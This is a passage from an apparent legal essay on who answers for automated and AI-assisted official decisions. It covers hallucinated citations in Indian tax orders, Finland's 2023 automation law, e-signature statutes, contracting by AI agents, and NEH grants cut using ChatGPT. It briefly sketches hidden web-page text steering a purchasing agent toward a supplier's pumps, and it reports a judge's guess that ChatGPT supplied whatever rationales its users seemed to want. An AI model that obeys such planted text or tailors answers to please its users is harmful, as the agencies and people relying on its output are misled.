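Other courts soon faced similar orders. The Delhi High Court, citing *KMG Wires*, told tax departments to verify every judgment before issuing a notice or completing an assessment, and to take full responsibility for citations that come from AI (itatonline's *MS J M Jain Prop Sh Jeetmal Choraria versus Union of India*). Taxmann's *HC Warns Authorities Against Blind Reliance on AI-Generated Judgments* covers a Commissioner's order that, according to the taxpayer, dismissed four core defences by citing invented or irrelevant decisions. The Delhi High Court also set aside an order dated 24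 February 2026 in which an official hearing a taxpayer's appeal had relied on invented decisions (TaxGuru's *Delhi HC Sets Aside CIT(A) Order for Relying on Hallucinated Judicial Citations* (2026)).

In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, a 2026 insolvency case, the Supreme Court stated the general rule that an order relying on fabricated precedents, even indirectly, cannot stand. Tribunals may still use AI under human oversight. Minocha (2026), in *SC Sets Aside Insolvency Orders Due to Reliance on AI-Generated Fake Precedents*, notes that the court also told the Bar Council of India to set up a committee on guiding principles and disciplinary measures. The Bar Council regulates advocates, so its measures would not apply to a tax officer who cites an invented case.

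## Named officials who answer for automated decisions in Finland

The Indian tax officer who cited invented cases had handled the file and could answer for the mistake, but when software decides a case alone, no official has handled it. This is a constitutional problem in Finland, where officials are personally liable under criminal and civil law for what they do in office. A 2019 investigation of automated tax decisions made the problem public. Since May 2023, Finnish authorities that automate decisions have had to name the people responsible for the software.

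### Personal responsibility in the constitution

Section 118 of the Finnish constitution makes each official responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. A member of a board is responsible for any decision they supported. An official who prepares a case and proposes the outcome is also responsible for the decision, unless they record a dissent. Anyone who suffers a loss or whose rights are violated through an unlawful act can demand that the official be punished and claim damages from the public body or the official, as statute provides.

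Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen (2025), in *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary*, point out that the drafters of Finland's constitution deliberately placed criminal liability on individuals. That makes a fully automated decision harder to fit into Finnish law than into German law, where the main concern is whether the recipient can recognise the authority.

### The tax decisions

Maija Sakslin, a Deputy-Ombudsman who oversees the legality of official conduct for Parliament, investigated the Tax Administration after taxpayers complained. Suksi's *Lagbundenhetskravet vid automatiserat beslutsfattande i myndighetsverksamhet enligt finsk rätt* describes two of the cases. In one, a return contained a contradiction about the type of tax. Software sent requests for clarification, and when these didn't resolve it, issued an assessment with a 20% surcharge and late-payment charges.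 The taxpayer had already paid the tax and got the assessment cancelled only by asking for a review. In the other, software sent 11,000 farmers and other primary producers groundless letters threatening them with estimated assessments and surcharges. According to the Tax Administration, none of them had to pay anything as a result.

Each year, without human involvement, the system sent about 300,000 reminders about missing returns and issued more than 112,000 estimated assessments.

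Sakslin decided the case on 20 November 2019. Her main finding was that the procedure was unlawful because it had no proper basis in statute. The tax laws mentioned automation only for investigating cases, not for deciding them. Taxpayers with questions got a general telephone number, and the people who answered it had played no part in the decisions. Sakslin also doubted that anyone properly examined the explanations taxpayers sent in.

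Sakslin also asked which official was answerable when none had handled the case. The Tax Administration pointed to the "process owners", the officials in charge of each automated process. Mäntylä and colleagues explain that she found this link too indirect to satisfy the constitution. In her statement on the later draft law (Eduskunnan oikeusasiamiehen kanslia, *Lausuntopyyntö luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, 2022), she recalled her regret that the Tax Administration had adopted automation so widely without a proper legal study.

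### Why the director general could not answer for everything

Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee, which checks whether bills comply with the constitution, dealt with the same question in 2019. The government wanted to let the Immigration Service automate some decisions, and its bill made the service's director general answer for the procedure and every decision it produced. The advantage was that everyone would know the responsible person's name.

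In Perustuslakivaliokunta's *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 7/2019 vp* (2019), the committee rejected the arrangement as illusory and artificial. It was unclear which acts the director general would answer for, since no person controlled the individual decisions. The bill also implied that nobody else could be responsible, which contradicted section 118. The committee insisted that automation must not make the constitution's rules on responsibility meaningless, and that the law must ultimately be able to connect an automated procedure to officials who answer for their own acts.

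It also considered automation unsuitable for decisions that involve wide discretion. It wanted the government to prepare general legislation instead of a separate bill for each agency. In 2021 the Chancellor of Justice, another overseer of legality, reached a similar conclusion about Kela, the social insurance institution. Kela admitted that its automated decisions lacked a clear enough legal basis.

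### The 2023 legislation, step by step

*Eduskunnan vastaus EV 303/2022 vp* contains the text that Parliament (Eduskunta) adopted in February 2023. The text adds a chapter to the Administrative Procedure Act on when authorities may automate decisions, and another to the Act on Information Management on how they must introduce and run automated systems.

1. The authority selects cases that need no case-by-case consideration. It may also automate the rest of a case after an official has assessed the points that do need consideration.
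2. People write the processing rules in advance. The documentation must show how the rules avoid discrimination, how the authority investigates a case and hears the person, and how it gives reasons. It must also identify an approver, whose task is to check that the content is lawful.
3. Before using the system, and whenever it changes the procedure, the authority checks that the system matches the documentation. It must name the person responsible for this quality assurance.
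4. The authority makes a deployment decision, which is a formal decision to start using the system. This sets out the legal grounds, lists the supporting documents, identifies who made it and gives a contact for questions. The authority publishes it on its website.
5. Once the system is running, the authority monitors the results and must promptly correct any error that could affect a decision. It must name the person responsible for monitoring and errors.
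6. Each decision must state that it is automated and where the recipient can find the deployment decision.
7. An individual must be able to request a free review by the authority, and software may not decide the request. The authority needn't offer this review if it granted what the person asked for and nobody else is affected.

According to Mäntylä and colleagues, the ban on automated reviews has limited exceptions in areas such as tax. This is awkward because the reform grew largely out of complaints about tax.

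The authority must also be able to show, for at least five years, which rules decided a particular case and where people took part. HMRC's microfiche in *Marano* would not have met this standard.

Many people who build and maintain these systems work for public bodies without being civil servants. The legislation therefore applies officials' criminal liability to them when they carry out these tasks, except that they cannot be sentenced to removal from office. That provision does not mention a software supplier's staff. If a supplier makes a programming error, the official who should have found it in testing may be the only person who can be held criminally liable.

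### Rules written by people

The legislation defines processing rules as rules that a natural person draws up in advance. Mäntylä and colleagues conclude that this excludes machine learning from fully automated decisions. They read Germany's section 35a as leaving room for systems that learn from data. The Finnish definition makes responsibility easier to trace, because an investigator can compare the approved rule with the statute.

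Traficom, the transport and communications agency, automates decisions in cases that customers start and in cases it starts itself. It says it does not use learning AI to make these decisions. A public official decides any case that needs further investigation or individual assessment.

The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) works in much the same way. Its rules come from legislation or its established practice, and a case that does not meet the conditions goes to an officer. PRH also distinguishes automated decisions from those in which software prepares a draft and an officer verifies and finalises it and makes the decision. The new rules on automated decisions do not cover the second kind, for which the officer answers in the ordinary way.

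Finland's most detailed duties apply to its most predictable software. Mäntylä and colleagues report Suksi's view that learning systems may still assist officials. An agency could therefore let a language model draft refusals without publishing a deployment decision, as long as an official really decides each case.

### One registration decision

Suppose the PRH has automated some registration renewals, and Aino Lehtonen, a sole trader in Tampere, applies for one on the Monday after a Saturday deadline. Finnish law normally moves a Saturday deadline to the next working day, but the processing rule only compares the two dates, so the software refuses her application as late. No officer sees the application, because comparing dates doesn't seem to need consideration.

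The refusal states that it is automated and where Lehtonen can find the deployment decision. It need not name anyone. She requests a review and explains about the Saturday. An official has to consider the request, notices the mistake and grants the renewal. That official answers for the second decision like any other. Several people might answer for the first:

| Person | Task | Answerable for the refusal if |
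|---|---|---|
| Approver of the processing rules | Check that the rules are lawful | The written rule left out the Saturday provision |
| Person responsible for quality assurance | Ensure that the system matches the documentation | The written rule was right but the software did not follow it |
| Person responsible for monitoring and errors | Find and correct mistakes | Earlier complaints had revealed the fault and nobody acted |
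| Maker of the deployment decision | Decide that the conditions for automation are met | The documents showed that they were not |

In Lehtonen's case, the obvious person to answer for the decision is whoever approved the rule. But the published decision has to identify only the person who made it, so she would have to ask the PRH for the documentation to find out who the approver was. The constitution supports such a request because it makes official documents public unless a statute restricts access. A prosecution over one overlooked Saturday is unlikely, since the Criminal Code exempts breaches of official duty that are minor overall. A charge would be much more plausible if the same rule had wrongly refused thousands of people and the person in charge of errors had ignored their complaints.

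The new chapters don't state what happens to an automated decision if the authority never made a deployment decision or never named a responsible official. The Austrian bill, by contrast, specifies which omissions prevent a decision from existing. A Finnish recipient can still request a review, but the law appears to deal with a missing formality mainly by holding the official who omitted it responsible.

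### Sweden's single sentence

Section 28 of Sweden's 2017 Administrative Procedure Act allows one official to make a decision alone, several to make it together, or an authority to make it automatically. It does not require a deployment decision or a named person for testing, and it does not limit automation to cases without discretion. If Lehtonen had applied in Sweden, the section would not have helped her find out who approved the rule.

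The Swedish approach has the advantage of being simple, and authorities could rely on it without first documenting every process. But the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* describes it as a provision that soon proved too simple and needed repair. Spain made bodies responsible instead of people. In 2024 a research report for the Nordic Council of Ministers singled out Finland as well advanced on liability for automated decisions. The researchers finished their work in December 2023, when many Finnish authorities were still within the 18 months they had to bring existing systems into line, so they were praising the rules rather than the results.

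### Is responsibility for a process enough?

An official who approves a rule does not know about individual cases such as Lehtonen's. In a Finnish thesis on the reform, Siivonen accepts that officials cannot answer for the lawfulness of an individual automated decision, because they can't influence its outcome. The new law instead makes them responsible for introducing and maintaining the system. A critic could fairly ask how these officials differ from the "process owners" whom Sakslin rejected.

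The main difference is that each person now has a defined task that they can fail to perform. Finnish criminal law requires offences to be precise, and checking whether a written rule is lawful is a much more precise duty than "being in charge of the process". The person who does this checking is also in a similar position to an official who prepares a case for someone else to decide, and the constitution has long held such officials responsible. According to Mäntylä and colleagues, the requirement to document who does what also protects officials, who should not have to guess their duties.

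The reply depends on whether the authority has sorted its cases correctly. Authorities have some latitude in deciding which cases need individual consideration, and the people who write the rules can build discretion into them without noticing. If the rules don't mention an applicant's unusual circumstances, there may be no one with a duty to consider them until she asks for a review.

That makes her complaint an important part of the system. Riikka Koulu and a colleague at the University of Helsinki read the statements that organisations submitted while the government was drafting the law, and found the citizen's point of view conspicuously absent. Yet the authorities rely on citizens to report faults. People tend to trust computers, and someone who doesn't understand how a decision was made can't easily tell that it is wrong. The taxpayer with the 20% surcharge noticed the error because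 he knew he had already paid.

The law addresses part of this criticism by requiring authorities to look for errors even when no one complains. It also guarantees a free review, and people at least learn from the notice that no official has looked at their case. But the 2023 legislation exempts automated decisions from the requirement to name a contact person, although the overseers had criticised both Kela and the Tax Administration before the reform for leaving that name out. Lehtonen therefore has to start from a web page to find an official she can contact.

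Personal liability may also make errors harder to find. Safety researchers in aviation and medicine have found that staff who fear punishment report fewer mistakes, and that blaming one individual can leave the faulty system in place. In Finland, the person in charge of errors must document each error, its effects and its correction, and this record may become evidence against that person or a colleague. Hirvonen (2022), in *Regulating automated decision-making in the public sector*, asks whether a person or a legal entity should be accountable.

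The usual reply is that a high threshold for punishment solves most of this problem. EU civil aviation rules generally protect staff who report incidents, unless they acted wilfully or showed serious disregard for an obvious risk. Finland's exemption for minor breaches offers some similar protection, but it does not expressly cover the person who reports the fault. Adding that protection would fit the Finnish model well. Shifting all liability to the agency would be more drastic and would bring back the problem that the Constitutional Law Committee identified in 2019, because no official would then answer for the decision.

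## Electronic signatures, seals and contracts made by software

Finnish law links an automated decision to people by requiring the authority to record who approved and tested the software. The recipient, however, usually has only the document, and statutes on electronic signatures determine what the marks on it prove. Legislators began passing these statutes around 2000, mainly so that nobody could reject a document just because it was electronic. The statutes cover a document's origin fairly thoroughly, but other law almost entirely governs whether anyone with authority decided its contents.

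### People sign and organisations seal

The main EU statute is *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS. It defines a signatory as a natural person, so neither a company nor a program can sign. An organisation with legal personality can instead create an electronic seal, which shows a document's origin (who issued it) and integrity (that nobody has changed it since). A seal suits an automated letter because it doesn't imply that a person wrote the letter. Austria's Amtssignatur serves the same purpose.

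Signatures and seals each come in three levels:

| Level | Signature by a person | Seal by an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Any electronic data that the person attaches to a document, or links with it, in order to sign | Data that the organisation attaches or links to show origin and integrity |
| Advanced | Identifies the signer, relies on secret data under the signer's sole control, and reveals later changes | The same, except that the organisation's control need not be "sole" |
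| Qualified | Advanced, plus a certified signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider | Advanced, plus the same two additions |

Under Article 25, a court can't refuse a signature merely because it is electronic or falls below the qualified level. A qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, and every member state must recognise it. The legal effect of lower-level signatures depends on national law. Under Article 35, a qualified seal creates a presumption that the data are intact and that their stated origin is correct, so anyone who disputes this has to bring evidence. The presumption doesn't cover whether the letter's contents are correct or whether an official approved it.

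A department can keep its sealing key on a server and let a program seal 10,000 letters overnight. A person who lets an AI agent use their qualified signature is in a weaker position. eIDAS allows a signer to leave the signing device with a provider and sign remotely, but only if procedures keep the key under the signer's sole control. That condition is probably met if the person has to enter a code for each signature, but probably not if the agent can release a signature without them.

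Under eIDAS, where a transaction requires an organisation's qualified seal, its authorised representative's qualified signature should be equally acceptable. eIDAS has no rule that lets a seal replace a signature, although national law may provide one, as German administrative law does for the strict electronic form. eIDAS also leaves the validity of contracts and other requirements of form to other law, so the Austrian rule that an official must approve a decision applies regardless of the seal's quality.

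### How a cryptographic signature works

eIDAS doesn't prescribe a technology, but advanced and qualified signatures generally rely on cryptography. Suppose Daniel Price signs Anna Hale's refusal letter in this way.

1. Price has two related numbers, called keys. He keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key.
2. A provider checks Price's identity and issues a certificate that links the public key to his name.
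3. Software runs the letter through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into one number of fixed size. Changing a single digit in the letter produces a completely different number.
4. Price's device combines the hash with his private key. The result is the signature.
5. Hale's software calculates the hash of the letter she received, uses the public key to check that the signature fits it, and checks that the certificate was valid when Price signed.

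An example with small numbers shows why this works. In RSA, a widely used method, the public key could be the pair 33 and 3, and the private key could be 7. Suppose the letter's hash is 5. Price's device calculates 5⁷, which is 78,125, divides it by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. Hale's software calculates 14³, which is 2,744, divides it by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the hash. If someone had changed £16,400 to £14,600 after Price signed, the hash would be different, say 6, and the check would fail. Anyone can work out the private key in this example, because 33 is obviously 3 times 11. Real RSA keys typically use a number of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor in a practical amount of time.

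The check proves that someone used Price's private key on exactly this text. The only inputs to the signature are the hash and the key, so the result is 14 whether or not Price read the letter. The eIDAS rules for validating a qualified signature cover the certificate, the device, the signer's control and the integrity of the text, but not whether the signer read it. The signing device must not prevent the signer from seeing the document first, but the signer doesn't have to look. The EU also left the application that displays the document out of the device's certification, so certification doesn't guarantee that the screen showed the text that the device signed.

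The US Government Publishing Office publishes the U.S. Code as PDF files with the digital signature of the Superintendent of Documents. Three extracts from the chapter on electronic signatures have signatures timed at 19:17:43, 19:17:45 and 19:17:49 on 18 August 2025. Six seconds is too short for a person to read all three, but the signatures are still accurate because the attached note certifies only that the document has not been altered since its release. Although they bear an official's title, the signatures therefore function as seals.

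A cryptographic mark can also serve as evidence of a date. Under eIDAS, a qualified time stamp is presumed to show the correct date and time, which makes backdating much harder.

### Spain's automated acts

Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 covers acts that a public authority carries out entirely by electronic means, without a public employee taking a direct part. Article 42 lets the authority mark these acts with either an electronic seal based on a qualified certificate or a secure verification code printed on the document. The recipient enters the code on the authority's official website to see the stored original.

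The code works on paper and needs no special software. But the recipient checks her copy against a version that the authority controls, so the code protects her better against an outside forger than against an authority that changes its own records. A seal on a file she has saved doesn't have this weakness.

Article 41, as restated in Spain's official gazette (BOE, 2023), requires the authority to designate in advance the body or bodies responsible for defining the system's specifications, for programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control, and if necessary for auditing the system and its source code. The authority must also name the body that counts as responsible when someone challenges the act.

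Suppose Marta Gil in Zaragoza receives an automated €40 surcharge for paying a local fee late. She paid on time, but the software treated the date the bank's file arrived as the payment date. The verification code proves that the letter is genuine. The designation identifies the body responsible for the surcharge, even if a separate IT department runs the software. If the same error affected thousands of people, the other designation would identify who should have caught it.

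Finland requires named people for comparable tasks and applies criminal liability to them. A Spanish designation lasts longer because a body remains when its staff leave, but article 41 makes no individual answerable for the €40 and sets no consequence if the authority never made the designation. Under Spain's general procedure statute, Law 39/2015, a defect of form makes an act voidable only if the act lacks a formal requirement indispensable to its purpose or the defect leaves the person unable to defend themselves. A court would therefore probably take a missing appeal body more seriously than a missing programming body, especially if Gil had missed a deadline because no appeal body was designated.

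Cerrillo and Velasco (2025) report that Spanish authorities use automated acts mainly for simple, routine tasks with little legal weight, such as issuing receipts for documents, checking data in applications and publishing notices. But article 41 doesn't exclude discretionary decisions or machine learning. An audit of source code can show whether Gil's software used the wrong date, but it would reveal much less about a generative model, whose behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set in training.

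### Intent to sign in American law

The two main US statutes on the subject are the federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (ESIGN) and the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* of 1999 (UETA), a model text for the states. Every state except New York has adopted UETA, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

Neither statute divides electronic signatures into levels. Both define an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that is attached to or logically associated with a record and that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record". The official comments on UETA accept a click on "I agree", a name in an email, and even a voice on an answering machine. A typed name, such as the one on the letters that ended many US humanities grants in 2025, is enough if the official adopted it with that intent. Both statutes include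 government agencies in their definition of "person", so an American agency can itself sign a record, whereas a European agency can only seal one.

A signature requires intent, so strong cryptography alone doesn't prove that someone has signed. According to the comments on UETA, a person may use a private key "solely as an access device", with no intention to sign anything. On that view, an Indian tax officer's log-in to the portal wouldn't be a signature by itself. The state would need to show that a later step, such as entering the code to generate the order, was meant as a signature.

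Both statutes also cover software that acts without a person's review, which they call an electronic agent. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* (ESIGN), nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent was involved in making it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. ESIGN doesn't explain when an action is attributable to a person, so that depends on other law.

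Most of the relevant state law comes from UETA. Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act, which may be proved in any manner. According to the comments, a person's acts include those of their tools, such as a company's computer that orders goods when stock falls to a set level and puts the company's name on the order. Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The necessary intention, according to the comments, "flows from the programing and use of the machine". State versions can follow Section 14 closely, as the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* does.

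Commercial law starts from the position of the other party, who can't see inside the program, and treats a business that puts a purchasing program online as having accepted the risk of what it does. The majority in *Pintarich* took nearly the opposite view, that a letter with no mental process behind it was not a decision. Justice Kerr, dissenting, applied much the same reasoning to the taxpayer as commercial law does to the other party. This reasoning is hard to carry over to public law because an authority has its powers only on the conditions in the statute, and it can't waive those conditions by using software.

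The American statutes on electronic transactions generally don't cover unilateral official acts. ESIGN applies to business, consumer and commercial dealings, which would normally leave out a tax penalty. UETA does include governmental affairs, but only dealings between two or more persons, and its comments exclude unilateral acts. Under the U.S. Code, ESIGN's general rule also doesn't apply to court orders, court notices and official court documents, including briefs and pleadings. Nor does it apply to notices of eviction from a main home, cancellation of health insurance or a utility shutoff. Electronic signatures on these documents can still be valid, but only if other rules allow them. Most of the exclusions are for documents that, if overlooked, could lead someone to lose a home, an essential service or a lawsuit.

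### Whose knowledge counts

UETA's drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its programming. They thought artificial intelligence might one day produce agents that learn and act autonomously, and they left the courts to deal with such agents. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed them in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 as a template for national legislation.

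The UNCITRAL (2025) text, published with a guide for legislators, expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can give different outputs for the same input. Under article 7, the parties may agree how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected result is no reason to deny attribution. The text uses "actions" rather than "decisions" to avoid implying that a system has a will of its own.

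The drafters also considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind when software acted for it. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into use. They dropped the idea because contract law varies so much between countries, and left the matter to judges.

Singapore's Court of Appeal had already ruled on the point for simpler software in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set prices automatically. In April 2017, after an oversight by Quoine, the exchange lost its feed of outside prices and most of the orders disappeared. Quoine's software then closed out some customers' positions by trading at B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had chosen that price for times when market data was missing. Quoine cancelled the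 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on unilateral mistake, a rule under which a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew. Neither side had been aware of the trades as they happened. The majority held that for deterministic programs like B2C2's, a court should look at what the programmer knew and intended, from the writing of the program up to the time of the contract. B2C2's programmer had set the price as a protection, not to exploit a mistaken buyer. The majority also thought the mistake concerned how the exchange would operate, not the terms of the trades, and it found for B2C2 on the contract claim.

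Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test makes sense for a program like B2C2's because the programmer decided the response in advance. With generative AI, it is hard to find anyone in that position. The company that trained the model knows nothing about the particular deal. The business that deployed the model comes closest, because it wrote instructions, set limits and perhaps ran tests, but it didn't choose the response.

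Suppose a supplier lists a pump at $62 when it meant $620. A buyer's AI agent notes in its log that the price looks like a typing error, then orders 100 pumps for $6,200 instead of $62,000. If a human purchasing clerk had written that note, a court would normally treat the employer as knowing about the mistake. Under the *Quoine* test, the buyer keeps the $55,800 saving because no programmer knew about the mistake. A business could therefore profit by making sure no employee reads the log.

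Lord Mance's approach handles this better, but it makes contracts less certain. Traders need to know that an automated deal will stand, and a party that regrets a bad price will be tempted to call it an obvious mistake. The log also calls for some caution, since the reasons a model writes down don't always match what produced its output. But the note at least shows that the buyer had the information.

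UNCITRAL's optional article 8 adopts a similar standard for some cases. A party can't rely on an automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the party knew, or should have known, that the other side didn't expect it. The supplier could use this rule if its own pricing software had produced the $62, but not if an employee had typed it, because the rule covers only the actions of automated systems.

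### An AI agent accepts an offer for a federal agency

Now suppose the buyer is a US federal agency and the price is correct. Greg Nolan, who manages the buildings at one of its research stations, tells an AI agent to replace the station's 100 pumps before winter. The agent finds an offer at $620 each, or $62,000 in total, writes "We accept" and adds the agency's name.

The contract can be electronic because ESIGN treats the agency as a person and the purchase is a commercial transaction. Attribution is less certain. ESIGN protects the contract only if the acceptance is legally attributable to the agency. UETA's reasoning and the model law would both attribute it to the agency, which used the software to buy pumps, but federal law governs federal contracts, so UETA is at most a persuasive guide.

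Intent is harder to establish. On UETA's reasoning, it comes from setting up and using the agent. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchasing, defines a signature more narrowly, as an individual's symbol, added with that individual's knowledge and consent, that shows "a present intention to authenticate the writing". Nolan didn't know about the agent's message, so it doesn't seem to contain his signature.

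Under the same regulation, only contracting officers may sign contracts for the government, within the limits of a written certificate of appointment. Nolan isn't a contracting officer, so the agency isn't bound. A private company might be, because the law often holds a business to the authority its employee appeared to have, but this generally doesn't apply to the US government. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a federal insurer's local representatives had told Idaho farmers that their whole wheat crop was insurable, although a regulation excluded most of it. The Supreme Court held that people who deal with the government take the risk that its representatives exceed their authority, even if the representatives themselves don't know the limits.

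If the supplier has already shipped the pumps, its best hope is ratification, in which an official with the necessary authority approves the purchase afterwards. Ratification requires, among other things, that the agency received the benefit, the price was fair, funds were available and a contracting officer could properly have made the contract.

Suppose instead that a contracting officer, Denise Carter, set up the agent. She told it to accept the lowest offer for one model of pump from a list of approved suppliers, up to $650 each and $70,000 in total. The agency then has a much better argument that she made the decision, just as HMRC's officers decided who would receive a notice to file. The definition of a signature still fits awkwardly, since Carter hasn't seen this acceptance. The rubber stamp in *Goodman v Eban* is a possible analogy, but the safer course is for the agent to prepare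 the contract and for Carter to sign it.

If Carter had only told the agent to find good pumps at a fair price, the argument would be weak. A contracting officer must determine that the price is fair and reasonable and that the supplier is responsible, meaning able to perform the contract and honest enough to be trusted with it. With only that instruction, the agent would have made both judgements. The problem would resemble *Bourgass*, where the prison officer's signature was genuine but the power belonged to someone else.

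Small purchases are easier because agencies can give ordinary employees written authority to buy items up to a threshold, generally $15,000 since October 2025. If Nolan had that authority, it would cover a $12,400 order for 20 pumps. But the authority belongs to him as an employee, so he would still need to show that the purchase was his and not just the agent's.

These rules protect public money from purchases that no accountable official approved. The supplier bears much of the risk, although it sees the same "We accept" in every version.

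### Proof of who sent the agent

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give the supplier more evidence of an agent's authority. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose extending the standards websites already use for log-ins. An agent would carry one credential that identifies it and another in which a person delegates specific powers to it. The supplier's system could then check that Carter had authorised this agent to buy pumps for up to $70,000.

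Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping. If the buyer is present, they cryptographically sign the exact basket and price. If not, they sign conditions in advance that the agent has to stay within, such as a price limit. The signed record shows whether a person approved this purchase or only a kind of purchase, a difference that could not be seen on Anna Hale's letter. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and asked for comments on how organisations could apply existing standards to them.

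Contracts could settle part of the question of attribution, since UNCITRAL lets the parties agree on a procedure for it, but businesses would need standard wording. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting model terms for the European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the Institute had not approved as of May 2026.

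The EU may already have a suitable way to record an AI agent's permission to spend up to a certain amount. Since its 2024 amendment, eIDAS has provided for digital wallets that hold electronic attestations, including attestations of a right or permission of a person "or of an object". The definition doesn't mention AI agents, however.

None of these proposals gives an agent authority that its sender lacks. A credential from Nolan would prove that a buildings manager had sent the agent. But if it stated his role and the limits of his power, the supplier could ask for a contracting officer before shipping.

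A credential also can't show that the agent followed its instructions. A dishonest supplier could hide text on its web page that makes a generative model choose its $649 pumps over better ones at $560. The purchase would be within Carter's $650 limit, and every signature would pass the check. The agency would lose up to $8,900 on 100 pumps and would probably find out only if someone compared the offers.

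## Grant terminations selected with ChatGPT and sent over an official's name

Typing an official's name on a letter does not give the sender authority they lack, and neither does an AI agent's digital credential. Over three days in April 2025, more than 1,400 American scholars and institutions received letters ending their humanities grants, worth over $100 million in total. The letters bore the name of the head of the granting agency, but staff from another part of the government had chosen the grants, partly with ChatGPT, and added his name.

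On 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v National Endowment for the Humanities*, a federal court in New York declared the terminations unlawful. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes almost day by day how the letters came about.

### How DOGE staff chose the grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds research, archives, museums and teaching. Congress authorized its grants to be awarded by a chairperson, who must normally wait for a recommendation from a council of private citizens. The agency rarely terminated grants. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only "a couple" of terminations, in cases where the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

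Early in 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created by executive order. Neither had worked in government or on grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay" and filed some of the results under "Craziest Grants".

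Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and used the same prompt every time to ask whether the description related at all to DEI. He requested a factual answer of under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and including a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read the grant applications.

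Some of the answers were plainly wrong. ChatGPT labeled a history of the plastics industry's lobbying of American cities as related to DEI because the industry had influenced municipal officials. It gave the same label to a scholarly edition of the laws inscribed in ancient Rome, because the edition would help people understand Roman history and law, and to a project to restore the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York, because the project celebrated the culture of the period.

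McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred that the two men wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them. That is a guess, though, and ChatGPT answered no for some projects. The prompt is enough to explain many of the errors, because almost any work in the humanities relates "at all" to some culture or group, and a 120-character limit leaves little room to say why that matters.

Fox's lists marked about 1,477 grants "to cancel". Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. DOGE had marked 1,057 of the cancelled grants as DEI. The other 400 or so were cancelled because the Biden administration had awarded them and DOGE wanted to start over.

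### What the acting chairman did

Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, received the lists with a one-line "DEI Rationale" beside each grant. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the rationales, and he later testified that he did not consider AI a suitable tool for the job.

On 31 March Fox wrote to McDonald that there was "pressure from the top" and that DOGE would prefer him to stay on its side. Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the line was a tactic to hurry McDonald. On 1 April McDonald replied that DOGE had no justification for cancelling a project if its own stated rationale showed no DEI component. He added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

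Under questioning, McDonald also disagreed with some of the rationales. One was for a grant to a library that wanted to digitise flap books, whose pages have movable paper parts. ChatGPT had written that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald said this mischaracterised the grant.

Fox drafted the letters and sent them from an email account outside the NEH. Each ended with "/s/ Michael McDonald", the usual American way of marking a typed signature. McDonald had allowed DOGE to use his name but had not typed it. In one version, Fox wrote that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and materially failed to comply with its terms, although nobody had checked whether any recipient had complied. He did not mention DEI, ChatGPT or DOGE, so a recipient could not tell from the letter who had chosen the grant or why.

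### Three grounds that did not depend on the signature

The court found no defect in the signature itself. McDonald had agreed to the use of his typed name, so the court would probably have upheld the letters if form had been the only issue.

Congress had given DOGE no power over NEH grants. The executive orders did not give it that power either, because they left decisions to agency heads and let DOGE only advise them. A president also can't create by order a power that Congress has withheld. The government was in an awkward position because it had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was "purely advisory", in order to keep DOGE outside the freedom of information law.

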